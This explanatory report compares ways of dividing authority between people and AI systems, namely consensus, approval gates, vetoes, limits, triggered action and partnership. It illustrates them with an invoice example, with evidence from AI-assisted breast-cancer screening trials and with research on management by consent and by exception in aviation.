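# Human oversight modes for AI systems: consensus, control, triggered action and partnership compared

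## Four ways to divide authority between people and machines

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and to step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and judges it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. That definition leaves open how a person and a machine divide any single decision, including who can start an action, who can stop it, and what happens if nobody responds. Four common arrangements are consensus, control, triggered action and partnership, which are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same small decision.

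### One invoice, four arrangements

Suppose a clerk and an AI agent handle a company's bills together. An AI agent is software that can take actions, such as sending money, as well as produce text. A supplier sends an invoice for $4,800.

Under consensus, either the clerk or the agent can propose the payment, but it goes out only if both agree. If the clerk is at lunch or the agent's check of the invoice never finishes, the supplier has to wait for the money.

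Under consensus, the person and the machine must both agree before an action goes ahead, whereas an approval gate only makes the machine wait for a person's approval. The two look the same when an agent proposes paying an invoice, because either way the clerk must approve it before the money leaves. They differ when the clerk proposes the payment. With an approval gate, the clerk can pay even if the agent's check fails, because only the person can block. Under consensus, a failed check stops the payment until the clerk fixes the problem. A related idea appears in older automation research. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* considers who should decide when a computer takes over part of a task, and one of its options divides that authority between operator and computer "through mutual suggestions and approvals".

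Control means that the agent acts and a person constrains it, through limits or a veto. For example, a limit can let the agent pay any bill under $5,000 from a supplier on an approved list without asking. With a veto, the agent can schedule the payment for noon tomorrow, and the clerk can cancel it until then. Either way, the payment goes through if the person does nothing. The company needs a separate rule for bills outside the limits, which it might have the agent reject or send to an approval gate.

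In triggered action, a condition fixed beforehand starts or blocks the payment automatically. For example, the system pays an invoice as soon as the warehouse has scanned in the goods and the quantity and price match the purchase order, but freezes the payment if the supplier's bank details changed the week before. Nobody decides on the individual invoice, so only the people who wrote the condition and anyone who holds an override can influence it.

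In a partnership, the clerk and the agent exchange information and adjust to each other before either settles on a decision. The agent reports that the bill is 20% higher than last month's. The clerk remembers a rush order. The agent finds the order, and also a clause capping rush fees at 10%, so the clerk phones the supplier. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, distinguish this collaboration from ordinary advice because information flows in both directions and each round builds on the one before. But the exchange doesn't settle who makes the final decision, so if the clerk leaves halfway through, some other rule has to determine whether the supplier gets paid.

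| Arrangement | Who can start the payment | Who can stop it | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Clerk or agent proposes | Clerk or agent | No payment |
| Approval gate | Clerk or agent proposes | Clerk only | No payment |
| Control by limits | Agent, inside the limits | Whoever sets the limits, beforehand | Payment, if inside the limits |
| Control by veto | Agent | Clerk, until the window closes | Payment |
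| Triggered action | The condition | Whoever sets the condition, or holds an override | The condition settles it |
| Partnership | Either | Depends on the rule that closes the discussion | Depends on the same rule |

The agent can be the same software in every row. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, show this with one agent, one set of tools and one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They vary only the user's role. An operator does the planning, and the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, does some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant can comment and ask for changes but cannot take over. Approvers and observers have still less to do. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very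 capable agent may still have to ask before every step.

### Ten levels and four functions

The most influential map of this territory comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the shortened version that most later writers use. In paraphrase:

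1. The person does everything unaided.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. It cuts the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears about it.
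10. It decides and acts with no reference to the person at all.

A single number can't show which parts of a task are automated. A machine can gather all the information, for example, while a person makes every decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the invoice, these are reading the document, comparing it with the purchase order, deciding whether to pay, and sending the money.

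Inagaki's example of heavily automated information-gathering is an engine fire during takeoff. The sensors may detect the fire immediately, but the aircraft delays the fire bell until it has climbed to, say, 400 feet, so that the alarm does not distract the pilots at a critical moment. The pilots still make every decision, but they use information that a machine has filtered. Inagaki also describes a similar division proposed by a US National Research Council committee on air traffic control. The committee thought that machines could and should do much of the gathering and analysis, and that human controllers should keep the decisions, apart from certain decision aids then under development. Similarly, a clerk in the accounts office who approves every payment may still depend entirely on the agent's reading of the invoice, and may therefore approve a wrong payment if the agent misreads it.

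Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale is nearly fifty years old and still in use. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) relates its own five levels to the scale's ten. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins its history of autonomy levels with the scale, then adopts the five roles of Feng and colleagues.

### A gate and a switch

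Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the move from level 5 to level 6 of the ten levels is a change in kind rather than one more small step. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". They call the person at this level a gate, because the computer can't act without their approval. At level 6 the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The person is then a switch, able to redirect a process that can run without them.

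If the clerk goes on holiday for two weeks and nobody covers, the bills go unpaid under an approval gate, but under a veto the system pays them all, including the forged ones.

Baum and Laux build their definitions on this. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default, that is, when nobody outside it intervenes, but the person can prevent, change or override them. A compulsory sign-off puts the person in the loop however routine it has become, because the output has no effect until they give it. A clerk on the loop who cancels a payment becomes necessary to that one outcome, so the two roles can look the same from the outside at that moment. The difference is that the payments an on-the-loop clerk leaves alone go through without the clerk's contribution.

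Before Baum and Laux, Inagaki had already drawn a line at this point on the scale, writing that the human operator keeps final authority up to level 5 and that level 6 violates the principle of "human-centered automation". That is debatable, since a clerk with a veto can still stop anything they notice in time. The causal version avoids this dispute because it depends only on whether the output appears when the person does nothing, which anyone can check by looking at how the system works. Baum and Laux call their scheme complementary to the ten levels, which still record things it omits, such as how much the machine reports afterwards.

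A person in the loop does not necessarily provide oversight. A clerk who approves every request without reading it is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is prepared and in a position to monitor the process and intervene in it. This distinction matters for interpreting the EU's AI Act.

They also sort correction from on the loop by its timing:

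- Live correction (they call it synchronous) happens before the output takes effect. The clerk sees tomorrow's payments in a queue and pulls one out. Hours may pass; what counts is that the money has not yet left.
- Correction afterwards (asynchronous) comes too late for the payment in question. An audit at the end of the month finds a forged invoice, and the company tightens its checks for the next one.
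- Correction in advance (anticipatory) shapes what the agent may do before it does it. The $5,000 limit is an example.

Of these, only live correction can change the individual decision. Correction in advance must also be distinguished from ordinary design, because every design choice constrains what a system does later. Baum and Laux require that people be able to revisit the constraint while the system is in use, based on how it behaves in that setting, so a threshold that nobody can change after delivery counts as ordinary design.

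### Where the four arrangements fit, and where they don't

Approval gates fit well under "human in the loop", as do vetoes and limits under "human on the loop". A veto lets the person correct the system as it runs, while limits let them constrain it in advance.

Baum and Laux's definitions cover only half of consensus. The person is in the loop, since no payment goes out without them, but the definitions describe only the human's position and leave out the agent's power to refuse. The ten levels leave it out too, because each describes how far the machine may act for the person, and none allows the machine to block what the person wants to do.

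Triggered action is an even looser category. Inagaki puts the automatic ground-collision system of a combat aircraft at level 6, because it warns the pilot and takes over only if the pilot fails to respond. His "emergency logic", in which a critical event starts the automation with no human involvement, sits at level 7 or higher. In "executive logic", which is level 5, the event starts all the preparatory steps, but the final step waits for a person's approval. The term "triggered action" therefore specifies what starts the action, but not whether a person must approve it, can veto it or has no say.

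How quickly a system must act often determines how authority is divided. Baum and Laux describe a car that brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could object. If someone can adjust the braking sensitivity, they correct the system in advance rather than while it is braking. On the same journey, a driver who set the sensitivity may also have to confirm lane changes (in the loop) and be able to override the car's choice of route (on the loop).

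Partnership cuts across the scheme, because it concerns how a judgment forms, while the loop concerns whether the judgment is necessary. Baum and Laux draw a second distinction, between complementary and hybrid arrangements. In complementary arrangements, the person could have reached the same judgment by independent means, as when a radiologist reads a mammogram that software has also flagged. In hybrid ones, the person thinks through the machine's representations, as when a surgeon views tissue with an AI-generated overlay. A partnership can be either, and may drift from complementary to hybrid. As the clerk learns to see invoices the way the agent presents them, the clerk's judgment becomes less useful as a second opinion.

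Even clear cases depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. If the system is only the machinery, the inspector is outside it and corrects its output, but if the system includes the inspector, it has a human in the loop. Describing a person as in or on the loop therefore requires naming the process, such as drafting a payment or releasing it.

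### Safety, speed and quality

Comparing the arrangements takes three yardsticks.

An arrangement's safety depends on how much harm it misses or causes. The basic measure counts two kinds of error. A false negative is a case that should have set off an alarm and didn't, such as a forged invoice that the company pays. A false positive is a harmless case wrongly flagged, such as an honest invoice refused. The measure should also account for severity, since one forged bill for $200,000 matters more than a dozen duplicate charges for printer paper. It should include harm that overseers introduce as well, since Gaube and colleagues stress that human oversight can add its own errors and biases. All of this requires a later source of truth, such as an audit, because false negatives go unnoticed if nobody establishes which invoices were forged.

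Speed has two parts, delay and human time per decision, which can move in opposite directions. A 24-hour veto window delays every payment by a day but may take no one's time, while an approval gate that needs twenty seconds of attention can hold up a bill for a whole weekend. Inagaki describes a simulation, done with Furukawa and Niwa, that shows something similar in a nuclear plant. It modelled the emergency steps after a tube rupture in a steam generator, including closing a valve, at levels 5, 6 and 7. The best level depended on whether the aim was to save time or effort, since level 6, the veto window, gave the shortest expected time to finish, while level 7, where the machine acts and then informs, put the least mental workload on the operator.

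Quality is the share of all decisions that are good, with needless refusals counted as failures. It can fall while safety rises. Suppose 20 of 1,000 invoices are forged (the numbers here are invented). The clerk would pay 20% of the forged invoices and the agent 10%, and each would wrongly refuse 5% of the honest ones. If their errors are independent, a forged invoice is paid under consensus only when both miss it, which happens 2% of the time (0.20 × 0.10). But an honest invoice is refused whenever either objects, which happens 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.95).

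| | Forged invoices paid (of 20) | Honest invoices refused (of 980) | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 4 | 49 | 94.7% |
| Agent alone | 2 | 49 | 94.9% |
| Consensus, independent errors | 0.4 | 96 | 90.4% |
| Consensus, clerk accepts whatever the agent clears | 2 | 49 | 94.9% |

Consensus with independent errors is the safest arrangement in the table but has the worst quality. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much a forged invoice costs the company compared with an angry supplier, so a single percentage cannot replace all three measures. The last row shows how much the results depend on the errors being independent. If the clerk has automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, the company gets the same results as it would from the agent alone and also pays for the clerk's time.

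Gaube and colleagues rank the aims of oversight by how demanding they are, and their ranking fits these measures. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails. Next is error detection, where the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, where person and machine together outperform either alone. In the invented figures, consensus with independent errors achieves synergy on safety but not on quality.

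### Comparing like with like

A comparison of every recorded approval gate with every recorded veto would mostly reflect differences between the tasks, because people tend to put gates on dangerous, slow work and triggers on fast, well-understood work. Manheim and Homewood mention the automation of fuel injector pumps, which runs too quickly for any human to supervise and works within strictly defined limits. If such pumps go wrong less often than surgery does, that is not evidence about the merits of triggers. Irons and colleagues list features of a task that bear on the choice, including its complexity, variability, uncertainty and reliance on unwritten expert knowledge. Each of these also affects how often people and machines make mistakes. The frequency of bad cases matters too, since checking invoices when one in fifty is forged is a different test from checking them when one in ten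 thousand is.

The remedy is to hold the task fixed and change the arrangement. An early experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), tried various divisions of work between operator and computer on a single dynamic control task. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a study of people working with software agents, participants carried out a mission at several levels of autonomy, and the researchers measured the percentage of targets correctly identified, workload and stress. Participants did significantly worse by hand than with agents that needed their consent or agents that acted subject to their veto. This is decent evidence for having the agents, but it doesn't show whether consent or a veto works better.

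A comparison on the same task can still mislead if the machine never fails during it. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave participants a simulated air traffic control task with either more or less automated help in detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, those with less help stepped in faster. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* reports a compatible pattern from Kaber and Endsley's work with their own ten-level scale. Performance was best at low to intermediate levels, and higher levels made it harder to recover when the automation broke down. One of the best setups, which this report would call a partnership with an approval gate at the end, had person and machine share the monitoring, planning and selection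 of options and left the final decision to the person.

Simulations like these can change the arrangement while keeping everything else the same, but nobody loses money or gets hurt in them. Real workplaces seldom allow such clean comparisons, so the cases below favour tasks on which people tried more than one arrangement, such as breast-cancer screening, or coding agents that ask before each command in one setup and run within fixed limits in another.

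## Breast-cancer screening: requiring two readers to agree

Breast-cancer screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, usually every two or three years. A radiologist, called a reader, decides whether the images look normal or the clinic should recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. A missed cancer (a false negative) can keep growing until the next round or until the woman notices a lump. A needless recall (a false positive) causes her some anxiety and perhaps leads to a needle biopsy.

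Most organised screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains in describing the Norwegian programme. European guidelines recommend the practice, but several countries struggle to keep it up because they have too few experienced breast radiologists, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. This shortage is a large part of why there is interest in having AI do one of the two readings.

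*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how Germany's screening programme uses two readers. Two radiologists read the images independently. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets the all-clear. If at least one does, both readers discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, and the woman is recalled only if the suspicion remains. The conference mostly arbitrates cases on which the two readers disagreed. Some other programmes ask a single further reader to do this.

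### Both must agree, or either is enough

Suppose 10,000 women are screened and 60 of them have cancer. Each reader catches 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, and the readers' errors are independent. One reader alone finds 48 cancers (0.80 × 60) and flags 497 healthy women (0.05 × 9,940), about ten for every cancer found, because cancer is rare.

The effect of adding a second reader depends on how the two opinions are combined. If both must agree before the clinic recalls a woman, the pair catches 64% of cancers (0.80 × 0.80), or about 38, and flags 0.25% of healthy women, or about 25. This eliminates almost all needless recalls, but the programme pays for two radiologists and finds ten fewer cancers than with one. If either reader can trigger a recall, the pair misses only the 4% of cancers that both readers miss, and finds about 58. It also flags about 969 healthy women,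 nearly twice as many as one reader.

Requiring both readers to agree before recalling a woman is a consensus rule. So is letting either reader recall her, because both must then agree before she is sent home. Requiring agreement before an action protects only against taking that action wrongly. With the invoices, the dangerous action was payment, so it was obvious that payment should require agreement. In screening, recalling a woman and sending her home can both be mistakes, and sending her home with a cancer is usually the worse one. A policy that "the radiologist and the AI must agree" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which action requires their agreement.

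Arbitration is a way to avoid this choice. In the example, both readers flag about 63 women and disagree about another 964, of whom only 19 have cancer. A perfect arbiter would pick out those 19, so the programme would find 58 cancers and make 25 needless recalls. Real arbiters fall well short of that, but they remove many false alarms. Eisemann and colleagues' estimates imply that for every 10,000 German women screened without AI, 1,111 cases go to a conference, 383 women are recalled and 57 cancers are found. The conference decides against recalling about two-thirds of the women it discusses.

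### When both readers make the same mistake

The readers' errors were independent in the example, but some tumours are so faint that almost any reader would miss them, and some harmless shadows look alarming to everyone. Suppose half of each reader's mistakes are on women whose scans the other reader also misreads.

| Rule for recalling a woman | Cancers found (of 60) | Healthy women recalled (of 9,940) |
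|---|---|---|
| One reader | 48 | 497 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 38 | 25 |
| Both must agree, half the errors shared | 42 | 248 |
| Either is enough, independent errors | 58 | 969 |
| Either is enough, half the errors shared | 54 | 746 |

Under "either is enough", the second reader now finds six extra cancers instead of ten. Under "both must agree", the pair recalls ten times as many healthy women as independent readers would. Each rule's drawbacks are also smaller.

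*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske et al., 2026) reports results from a German screening unit where two radiologists and an AI each read the same scans. The average radiologist caught 76.5% of the 115 cancers. Two such radiologists would have caught 94.5% between them if their errors were independent, but the actual pairs caught 91.3%. The AI alone caught 88.7%. One radiologist plus the AI caught 96.5%, close to the 97.3% expected if their errors were independent. This suggests that a radiologist's errors are less correlated with the AI's than with another radiologist's, although the differences amount to only a few cancers.

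All of these percentages are too high, because the 115 cancers include only those that at least one of the three found. Cancers that all three missed are not in the data, and these shared errors matter most here. The study therefore probably understates how much the readers' errors overlap.

### Three ways to bring in AI

In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screening examinations and sorted them by what the AI did. As an independent reader, the AI replaces one of the radiologists and its verdict counts as a vote. In triage, its risk score determines how many people, if any, read a scan. In the simplest arrangement, the AI marks suspicious spots on the image and has no vote.

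In the table below, a ratio of 1 means the same result as the usual reading without AI, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Role of the AI | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reader (6 studies) | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | Half the first readings in most studies; arbitration between 21% lower and 305% higher |
| Triage (5 studies) | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | 44–70% fewer first readings, but 19% in one study |
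| Marks shown to the radiologist (2 studies) | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | Same number of readings |

Triage looks best, since it saved the most reading and was the only type with a clear fall in recalls. But its steady detection rate is partly a result of study design. As Sossavi and colleagues point out, each triage study set its threshold to preserve the programme's past sensitivity (the share of cancers it catches). The studies usefully show that such a threshold exists, but they provide less evidence of how well one chosen in advance would work elsewhere.

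The result for marks comes from two before-and-after studies. Detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 per 1,000 women in the Spanish study and from 5.9 to 7.3 in the US study. Other changes between the two periods could have contributed, and the confidence interval runs from a 10% fall to a 91% rise.

Nine of the 13 studies replayed old mammograms, which weakens the collection as a whole. If the AI flags a woman whom nobody recalled at the time, she never had the tests that would show whether it was right. Replays therefore tend to miss the extra cancers an AI might find. Their results also depend on assumptions about how a human arbiter would have responded when the AI disagreed.

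### Where the saved work goes

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, avoided the replay problem by having two radiologists and an AI read each of 55,581 women's mammograms as they came in. If any of the three flagged a scan, it went to the usual human meeting. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, the two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist plus the AI found 261, and all three together found 269. Based on the detection rate that Sossavi and colleagues report, the AI alone would have found 246. Because every arrangement used the same women, differences between patients cannot explain the different totals.

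The AI's vote in this design is weaker than a colleague's. It can send a scan to the meeting when the radiologist would have cleared it, but only the people there can decide to recall the woman. In effect, clearing a scan without discussion requires consensus between radiologist and AI, while a recall requires human approval.

In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one radiologist with AI halved the number of first readings, and the consensus meeting's caseload fell by 21%. But arbitration rose by 270% in Sharma and colleagues and by 305% in Marinovich and colleagues, two of the replay studies covered by Sossavi and colleagues.

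An AI that makes different mistakes from a radiologist is a good second reader, but it also disagrees with the radiologist more often, and someone has to resolve each disagreement. In the example of 10,000 women, two readers who share half their false alarms disagree about 497 healthy women, while two independent readers disagree about 944.

The time saved depends on how many people arbitrate each scan. In Marinovich and colleagues' Australian replay, arbitration rose from about 5% of scans to about 20%. For 10,000 women, that means 10,000 fewer first readings and about 1,500 more arbitrations. Suppose a reading takes one minute and an arbitration takes two minutes of each arbiter's time (both figures are invented). The programme would save 167 hours of reading. A single arbiter would use 50 of those hours, leaving 117, while a meeting of three would use 150, leaving 17.

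The results also depend on the AI's threshold. Elhakim and colleagues, whose study is in the pooled set, replayed 257,671 Danish mammograms with an AI in place of one radiologist, at two thresholds. When the AI was matched to a radiologist's sensitivity, arbitration rose by 78%, recalls rose from 2.7% to 3.4% of women, and detection fell from 5.7 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000. At a stricter threshold, arbitration rose by 38% and recalls did not change, but detection fell to 5.1 per 1,000. Neither fall in detection was statistically significant, though for the reason given above, a replay may miss cancers that only the AI would have found.

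Dropping arbitration altogether is worse. In Munich, Heywang-Köbrunner and colleagues used real mammograms to simulate recalling every woman flagged by either the radiologist or the AI, which is the "either is enough" rule in the table. The recall rate rose from 13.4% of women to as much as 25.5%, but the number of cancers found stayed the same.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study that ran an AI in the background of a screening service in Aberdeen and used its outputs for 10,889 women to model different workflows. In one workflow, the AI replaced the second reader only when it and the first reader both saw no reason for a recall. A second radiologist still read all the other scans. In the model, this workflow cut human reading by 37% and recalls by 12%, and still detected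 every cancer that ordinary double reading had found.

This is probably the closest thing in breast screening to a pure consensus rule between a person and a machine. It also requires agreement for the right action, since nobody is cleared on one opinion alone. But this was a simulation, in which the radiologists did not know that the AI's agreement would make their reading final. A first reader who knew might look less carefully.

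### AI as a third reader

A programme that prioritises avoiding missed cancers over reducing workload can keep both radiologists and add the AI. Lehnen and colleagues did this for 15,356 women. The radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results. Scans went to the consensus conference if a radiologist flagged them or the AI gave them its top score of 10.

The AI raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 115, conference cases from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls from 689 to 838. That is about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls for each extra cancer found. Nine of the ten extra cancers were invasive, and all nine belonged to a subtype that tends to grow slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists caught, four of them triple-negative, an aggressive type. The AI would look slightly worse if the count were weighted by severity.

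Lehnen and colleagues also calculated the results of replacing one radiologist with the AI. The radiologist and the AI would have missed four or five of the 115 cancers, compared with ten for two radiologists, though the difference was not statistically significant. The conference would have had 1,848 cases, still about a third more than with two radiologists.

De Vries and colleagues used disagreements between the AI and radiologists more sparingly. The radiologists in Aberdeen completed their double reading and any arbitration first, and saw the AI's recommendation only when it was to recall a woman they had decided not to recall. That happened for 1,345 women. After a further review, the clinic recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers. Of the reviews, 63% took half a minute or less.

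For four of those 11 cancers, arbiters had already overruled a radiologist who had been suspicious. So arbitration produces false negatives, and an objection raised afterwards can catch some of them.

De Vries and colleagues' main workflow added this extra check to the consensus rule above. It increased detection by 10.4% and left recalls almost unchanged. It reduced human readings by 31% if one person handled each arbitration, 25% with two and 19% with three. Using three people instead of one can therefore remove more than a third of the reduction in readings.

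### MASAI: one reader or two

The strongest evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, but it did not test a consensus rule. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the AI's marks on scans scoring 8 or more. The control group had ordinary double reading without AI.

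The AI was used to allocate human attention, and was not used to decide whether a scan was normal, except at the very top of the risk scale. According to Sossavi and colleagues, women in the highest 1% of risk were to be recalled unless the radiologist saw an obvious false positive. Other women were recalled only if a person decided to recall them, but for this group recall was the default and the radiologist's role was much closer to a veto.

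Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial had randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Its main measure was interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next round is due. They are the closest thing screening has to a check on missed cancers, although some tumours appear and grow between rounds. Estimates reported by ecancer suggest that readers could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram.

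| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the ratio of the groups' rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the rate by more than 20%. It narrowly met that goal, but did not show that the AI reduces interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

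AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that these results came with 44% less screen reading. That reduces the average from two readings per woman to about 1.1, so only around one woman in eight had a second reader. Removing the second radiologist for the rest did no detectable harm overall, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every scan needs two people.

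However, MASAI both moved radiologists away from low-risk scans and showed them the AI's marks on high-risk ones. The trial can't separate the two effects, so the marks may account for more of the extra cancers detected than the allocation does.

Denmark's Capital Region has used AI in its routine screening service since November 2021 to decide whether one or two readers examine each mammogram, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. De Vries and colleagues cite a 33.5% fall in reading workload there and a 20.5% fall in recalls.

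### PRAIM: an alert after the radiologist has decided

In PRAIM, a German study reported by Eisemann and colleagues, two radiologists still read each woman's scans, and they could choose to use an AI-supported viewer. The viewer put a "normal" tag on scans that the AI rated as very unlikely to show cancer. It also had a feature that the developers call a safety net. The radiologist first read the scan without being shown any suspicious region. If they cleared a scan that the AI rated as highly suspicious, an alert showed them where to look, and they had to accept or reject the alert.

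The radiologist commits to an opinion before seeing the AI's conflicting finding, which keeps the two judgments more independent than if the AI's marks were shown from the start. The radiologist may reconsider because of the finding but can still reject it.

Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the results were as follows.

| Stage of the alert | Women |
|---|---|
| AI rating high enough to trigger it | 3,959 |
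| Alert shown, because a radiologist had cleared the scan | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists accepted just under half of the alerts they saw, so they were not always deferring to the AI. The 204 cancers make up 12% of those found in the AI group. Some would have been found anyway, because the other radiologist might have flagged the same scan, so the alert added at most 204 detections. The 1,156 rejected alerts may have included cancers too.

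Eisemann and colleagues also counted how often radiologists sent scans to the consensus conference that the AI had tagged as normal. This happened 8,032 times and led to 1,905 recalls, which found 20 cancers. About 1% of these recalls found a cancer, compared with 38% of recalls made after a radiologist had judged a scan normal and then accepted an AI alert about it.

Screening with AI support detected an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without, and the consensus conference was about equally busy in both groups. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and does not always become dangerous.

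PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer, and they used it more often for easy cases. The AI rated 59% of scans as normal in the AI group and 53% in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this and for which radiologists read the scan. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, so much of the estimated benefit depends on the adjustment being right. A check with a placebo intervention, which should have shown no effect, showed almost none (0.8%). This is reassuring, but PRAIM is still weaker evidence than MASAI.

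The "normal" tags may cause automation bias. Radiologists sent about 5% of AI-normal scans to the conference whether or not they could see the tag, which suggests that they kept checking. But they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 of these scans in the AI group, against 2.3 in the control group. Those rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists had chosen which scans to read with AI, so the difference is at most weak evidence of automation bias. The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged as normal and 30 for untagged ones, which could mean that the tagged scans were easier or that radiologists read them less carefully.

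### Scans that no person reads

If people find few cancers among the scans an AI rates as normal, a programme might let the AI clear those scans alone. This would be triggered action rather than consensus, because a low risk score would trigger the clearance and no one would be in a position to object.

Eisemann and colleagues modelled this for PRAIM by assuming that no one read the scans rated "normal", which were 57% of the total. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, almost the same increase as when radiologists read those scans, and recalls would have been 15% lower. But screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among those scans, about one for every 13,000 women in the AI group.

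A team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot in Córdoba, Spain, has since tried it in practice. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on their study of 31,301 women, published in March 2026. The AI cleared low-risk scans by itself, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But the recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, and the extra recalls were among women whose scans the radiologists read. Detection and recall rose with ordinary mammograms but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, a layered form of X-ray.

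As in MASAI, the study combined fewer readings with AI support for the remaining ones, and that support may explain the extra cancers detected. More importantly, a detection rate doesn't include cancers in the scans that nobody looked at. Those are found only as interval cancers over roughly the next two years, so follow-up is the main way to judge this arrangement.

England is moving more cautiously. Its EDITH trial started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every scan, according to 张's Xinhua report, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). If the results are good enough, the health service may let a single radiologist read some of the scans that now need two.

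## Air traffic and air defence: machines that act unless a person objects

Two radiologists can discuss a mammogram without it changing, but an airliner covers about eight miles a minute while people decide what to do. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long compared two ways of dealing with this time pressure. Management by consent is an approval gate, in which the machine acts only after a person approves. Management by exception is usually a veto, in which the machine acts unless a person stops it, though the term also covers machines that act first and report afterwards.

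Management by exception began as advice to factory managers. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace it to writers such as Frederick Taylor, who recommended in 1911 that an assistant read all the reports first and point out anything unusually good or bad. The manager could then see the state of the business in a few minutes and spend the rest of the day on policy. Later writers assigned the assistant's job to a computer.

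### What pilots prefer

Researchers asked 206 airline pilots about management by consent (the automation acts only if the pilot approves), management by exception (it acts unless the pilot objects) and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it kept them in control. But high time pressure, heavy workload and low stakes made them more likely to favour management by exception.

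Low stakes are a good reason to skip the approval step, since a mistake would do little harm. Time pressure is a more doubtful reason, because a pilot who is too busy to approve an action is probably also too busy to notice that it needs stopping. A veto therefore protects pilots least in some of the conditions where they most want it. Letting the machine act unless the pilot objects may still be the right choice under time pressure, if doing nothing would be more dangerous than a mistaken action.

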